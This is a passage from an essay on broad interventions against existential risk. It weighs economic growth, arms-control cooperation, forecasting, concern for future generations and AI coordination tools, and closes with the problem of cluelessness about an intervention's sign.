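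If 20 more years of preparation would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds 0.125 percentage points and faster AI is safer overall. If 15 years would halve it, each lost year adds 0.167 points and faster AI is slightly more dangerous. Nobody could say which figure was closer to the truth, so Beckstead concluded that the overall effect was unclear. Commenting on the post, Tomasik guessed that AI was about ten times as dangerous as everything else combined. In that case, a one-year speed-up would do net harm if it raised the risk from AI by more than about 0.12% of its original value.

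### Cooperation between rival powers

Carl Shulman objected to the Kuznets curve on the grounds that rival governments may keep spending on dangerous weapons however rich they become, because they fear each other. Cooperation reduces that fear, whichever weapon is involved. It could also help governments agree on safety rules for technologies that do not exist yet.

Greaves and Tarsney are more confident that avoiding great-power war would reduce existential risk than that economic growth would. They suggest calming regional conflicts that could draw in larger countries, promoting cultural exchange, and protecting democracy in the great powers, since democracies rarely fight each other.

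Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging precedent. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, though these could still cause a catastrophe. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts, partly under treaties that let each side inspect the other. The treaties were not the only cause, because the end of the Cold War also gave both governments less reason to keep so many weapons.

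Biological weapons are a much harder case. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their weapons programme, partly through an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

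The convention had no inspectors. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, whereas missiles and their silos are fairly easy to count. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. Signing the convention therefore did little to reduce the suspicion that drove the Soviet programme.

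An agreement can even add to the danger if it makes the honest side careless. Suppose two countries each have a weapons programme with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If a treaty ends one programme and the other continues in secret, the total risk falls from about 0.2% to 0.1%. But if the honest country also stops preparing for outbreaks, and this doubles the chance that an accident becomes a catastrophe, the risk returns to about 0.2%. The United States avoided much of this danger by continuing to work on biological defence.

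Cooperation can also spread dangerous skills, as some civilian nuclear assistance did. Tomasik points out that development and trade may allow more countries to join an arms race, although they may also make those countries more willing to accept international rules. The case for cooperation is strongest when it lets each side check what the other is doing. The Soviet programme is a reason to doubt that warmer relations and a signed promise will stop governments from building weapons in secret without such checks.

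### Forecasting and judgement

People can prepare for a danger only if someone foresees it. Greaves and Tarsney suggest training more professional forecasters, directing them to important questions and making sure decision-makers use their answers. They think this work is unusually neglected. Governments already give education and peace a lot of attention, so an extra donor may achieve little there even if the goals are good.

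Experiments show that training can improve forecasts. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, funded a series of forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probability and common errors of judgement. The course lasted less than an hour, and the volunteers who took it were 6% to 11% more accurate than those who did not. The questions were mostly about political and economic events in the following year or so, and were very different from the question of when a new technology will threaten humanity.

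Forecasts can also help governments choose protective measures. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, experts estimated how much particular safeguards would reduce the risk of an attack. A health ministry could use those estimates to decide which safeguards to fund, while an attacker would learn little from them.

But weapons builders need good forecasts too. Shulman has suggested forecasting tournaments, prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) and "science courts" as ways to improve public decisions about AI and other developments. Tomasik replies in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that these methods would indirectly speed up technology and might accelerate arms races if militaries used them.

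Accurate beliefs about a rival's progress can also slow a race. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one, and Germany turned out to be far behind. Better intelligence about the German project in 1941 might have weakened the case for hurrying. However, the Americans continued working on the bomb after Germany's defeat, so knowing that Germany was behind would not necessarily have stopped them.

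As with other help for institutions, a donor can reduce the danger by choosing whom to train, such as public health agencies and treaty inspectors, and which questions to ask forecasters.

### Concern for future people

People who care more about future generations should be willing to give up more for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, lowering the planner's discount rate reduced the hazard rate several times as much as a similar proportional rise in wealth. Such concern also applies to any threat to humanity's future, including unidentified ones. Increasing it would be a narrower change than the moral enhancement Persson and Savulescu wanted, because people could care more about their descendants without becoming kinder in other ways.

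Opinions about human extinction seem fairly easy to change, at least briefly. In a study published in 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 1,000 British adults to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only 23% saw a greater difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second. The share was 50% among participants asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those who read that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future.

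The experiment measured questionnaire answers, which are weak evidence of what people would pay or vote for. Greaves and Tarsney doubt that anyone can reliably make moral improvements last. Unlike extinction, which is permanent, a concern for the future that one generation learns may not pass to its children. Motivated and talented people have also tried to change human values for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, so one more campaign may add little.

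Lack of concern for the distant future is also only part of the problem. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they discount the future at conventional rates. Officials who neglect a danger to living voters might keep neglecting it after voters come to care more about their great-grandchildren.

Concern for future generations could add to the danger if it made people impatient for a great future. Someone who accepts the argument about receding galaxies has a reason to want space travel sooner, and perhaps to support the advanced technologies it needs. Bostrom has argued that ensuring humanity eventually settles space matters more than settling it quickly, which would favour caution. A campaign that persuaded people of the value of the future but not of Bostrom's point could increase the danger its supporters wanted to reduce.

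People who care about the future may still want different things from it. Tomasik gives the example of shelters that would let survivors rebuild civilisation after a disaster. He thinks people like him, who give priority to reducing suffering, should probably oppose them, because survivors might later spread suffering through space. If ten people work for shelters and one works against them, the net effort in favour is nine. If education increases both groups a hundredfold, the net effort becomes 900, which is worse by the minority's standards even though the minority has grown too. Most longtermists would welcome the shelters, but the example shows that wider concern for the future does not produce agreement about how to protect it.

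### AI tools for reasoning and coordination

AI could make both forecasting and cooperation much easier. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes developing certain uses of AI sooner than the market would. Some, such as tools for forecasting, checking facts and examining moral questions, would help people understand their situation. Others would help people reach and keep agreements. For example, an AI system could inspect a weapons laboratory and report whether it had broken a treaty, without revealing its other secrets. Such a system might have made the Biological Weapons Convention easier to enforce, although both sides would have needed to trust it and let it in.

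Forethought expects companies to build most valuable tools eventually, so a donor could hardly bring an important one forward by decades. A donor might speed up a popular product by a few months, and a tool that makes little money by perhaps years. During rapid progress in AI, even a few months could affect whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant to reduce. People could speed up such tools by collecting examples of good work for AI systems to learn from, designing tests of negotiation tools, or persuading institutions to prepare for them.

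There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In a 2024 study, Google DeepMind scientists tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants in small groups gave their opinions on political questions, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might accept. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Agreement between rival governments would be much harder to reach, because they have secrets to protect and reasons to mislead a mediator.

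AI is now much more capable than it was in that experiment, and newer proposals are more ambitious. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a service that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine does, with the accuracy of a superforecaster. This is fairly realistic, since Alexander found that AI already equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But the service would help anyone planning an attack just as much, unless the provider refused to answer certain questions.

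The tools could do harm in other ways. Forethought warns that better coordination might help a small group seize and keep power. Technology that lets people make binding commitments could help them extort others with credible threats, or commit humanity to a choice before humanity is wise enough to choose well. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that AI could accidentally make the world harder to understand, and that malicious people could use it to confuse others.

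Building the tools could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, think this is a minor problem for negotiation tools, which contribute little to core AI development. Such tools might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from more dangerous projects. Tools that automate research are a more serious worry, because they involve the same trade-off as AI safety methods that also speed up AI.

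Some of this work may soon lose its value. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, automated research will let anyone willing to spend enough computing power build strong reasoning tools quickly. A donor might then spend two years perfecting a forecasting program that others can reproduce in a week. Training treaty inspectors to use such a program, or agreeing on rules for its use, would probably take longer than reproducing it, because people and institutions have to change.

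### Comparison with growth, science and education

The table compares the four candidates with the broad interventions that earlier sections examined.

| Broad gain | Does it reach hazards? | Does it reach protection? | What decides the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Yes, through money and workers for dangerous technologies | Yes, because richer people value safety more | Whether governments respond and protective work keeps pace |
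| Faster science | Yes, through earlier dangerous discoveries | Yes, through vaccines, detection and other defences | Whether the danger still depends on new discoveries, and whether solutions also come sooner |
| Education | Yes, where attackers lack skill | Yes, through skilled defenders and better-informed voters | What students learn and what they do with it |
| Cooperation between rivals | Sometimes, through shared technology or misplaced trust | Yes, through less war and less pressure to race | Whether each side can check the other |
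| Forecasting and judgement | Yes, if weapons builders use it | Yes, through earlier warning and better-chosen safeguards | Who uses the forecasts and what they ask |
| Concern for future people | Sometimes, through impatience for a great future | Yes, if people pay more for safety | Whether the concern lasts and leads to caution |
| AI tools | Yes, through faster AI or power for small groups | Yes, through better agreements and inspection | Which tools come first and who controls them |

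Greaves and Tarsney think the direction of education's effect on existential risk is clearer than the direction of growth's effect. They say better education would produce informed voters and more scientists, engineers and officials, some of whom would work on reducing risks. But other graduates would work on the technologies that create those risks. The case for education as a whole therefore looks closer to the case for growth than they suggest, although teaching public policy or disease control may protect more than general technical training does.

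The four newer candidates have the advantage that a donor can influence the conditions in the last column. For example, inspectors can check compliance with a treaty, and a forecasting team can work for a health agency. But nobody can direct all the gains from a richer world economy to protective work.

### When the sign is unknown

Every action also has effects that nobody can foresee. If a man helps an old woman across the road, he delays both of them by a few seconds. This slightly delays other people and eventually changes which children some of them conceive. Those children and their descendants will do far more good and harm than the man did by helping. Greaves (2016) asks in *Cluelessness* whether such effects leave people with no idea which actions are better.

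She argues that the unforeseen effects do not cancel out. If an action has 10,000 such effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. But before the man acts, he has no more reason to expect a good total than a bad one. The expected value of these effects is therefore zero, and he can ignore them when deciding whether to help.

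This reasoning gives equal probabilities to two possibilities when no evidence favours either, a rule that can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf. The rule seems to give a one-half chance that the book is red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a one-tenth chance if they are ten different colours. Greaves thinks the rule still works for cases like helping the old woman, where the two possibilities mirror each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

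Greaves agrees that a real problem remains when people have specific reasons to expect good effects and different specific reasons to expect bad ones. Economic growth, for example, may make people more willing to pay for safety, but it may also speed up dangerous technology before protection is ready. These effects work through different mechanisms, so no symmetry justifies assuming that they balance.

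In Beckstead's calculation, if halving the risk from AI could take anywhere from 10 to 20 years of preparation, bringing AI forward by a year could change total risk by anywhere from an increase of 0.085 percentage points to a decrease of 0.04. A single answer based on a figure in the middle would mostly reflect the choice of that figure. Some philosophers therefore represent such beliefs as a range of probabilities. A donor can then be confident about an intervention only if it looks good across the whole range.

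All four candidates have unpredictable but balanced effects, such as changing which children people conceive, and donors can ignore these. The difficulty comes from the conflicting reasons:

- **Cooperation** could reduce races or hide cheating. Inspection weakens the second possibility, so the conflict is milder for agreements that people can check.
- **Forecasting** could help either defenders or weapons builders. A donor can reduce the conflict by choosing whom to help, though useful methods will spread.
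- **Concern for future people** should increase spending on safety in the near term. Its effects over centuries are much less clear, because people disagree about what a good future contains and may stop caring about it.
- **AI tools** face the sharpest conflict, since the same project could help governments slow a dangerous race or make AI advance faster. Negotiation and inspection tools face less of it than tools that automate research.

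### Whether a protective intervention is still broad

A sceptic could object that these interventions favour protection only once donors narrow them. Forecasting seems safest when it serves health agencies, and cooperation seems safest when inspectors can examine particular weapons. If every broad programme needs such restrictions, donors might as well fund targeted work on pandemics or nuclear weapons and describe it as such.

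An intervention can be broad because it benefits many kinds of people or because it protects against many kinds of danger. People favoured broad interventions mainly because nobody knows which dangers future generations will face. That is a reason to protect against many dangers, but it does not require helping everyone equally. For example, forecasters who work only for civil protection agencies can still warn about pandemics, volcanoes and technologies that nobody has invented yet. Methods for checking compliance with a treaty without exposing a country's secrets could apply to nuclear, biological and AI agreements.

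Improving health systems falls between a broad and a targeted intervention, since it is not aimed at a single pathogen but would do little about nuclear war or dangerous AI. Greaves and Tarsney describe a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum international standard, which more than half of all countries did not meet. Better clinics and laboratories would help detect a natural or deliberate outbreak wherever it began, and the clinics would also treat ordinary diseases. Greaves and Tarsney find the case convincing even counting only the reduction in extinction risk.

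The objection is still partly right, because each restriction gives up some of the appeal of broad interventions. A donor who wants the gain to favour protection has to make decisions that a donor to schools does not, such as which officials deserve better forecasts or which agreements inspectors can enforce, and may make them badly.
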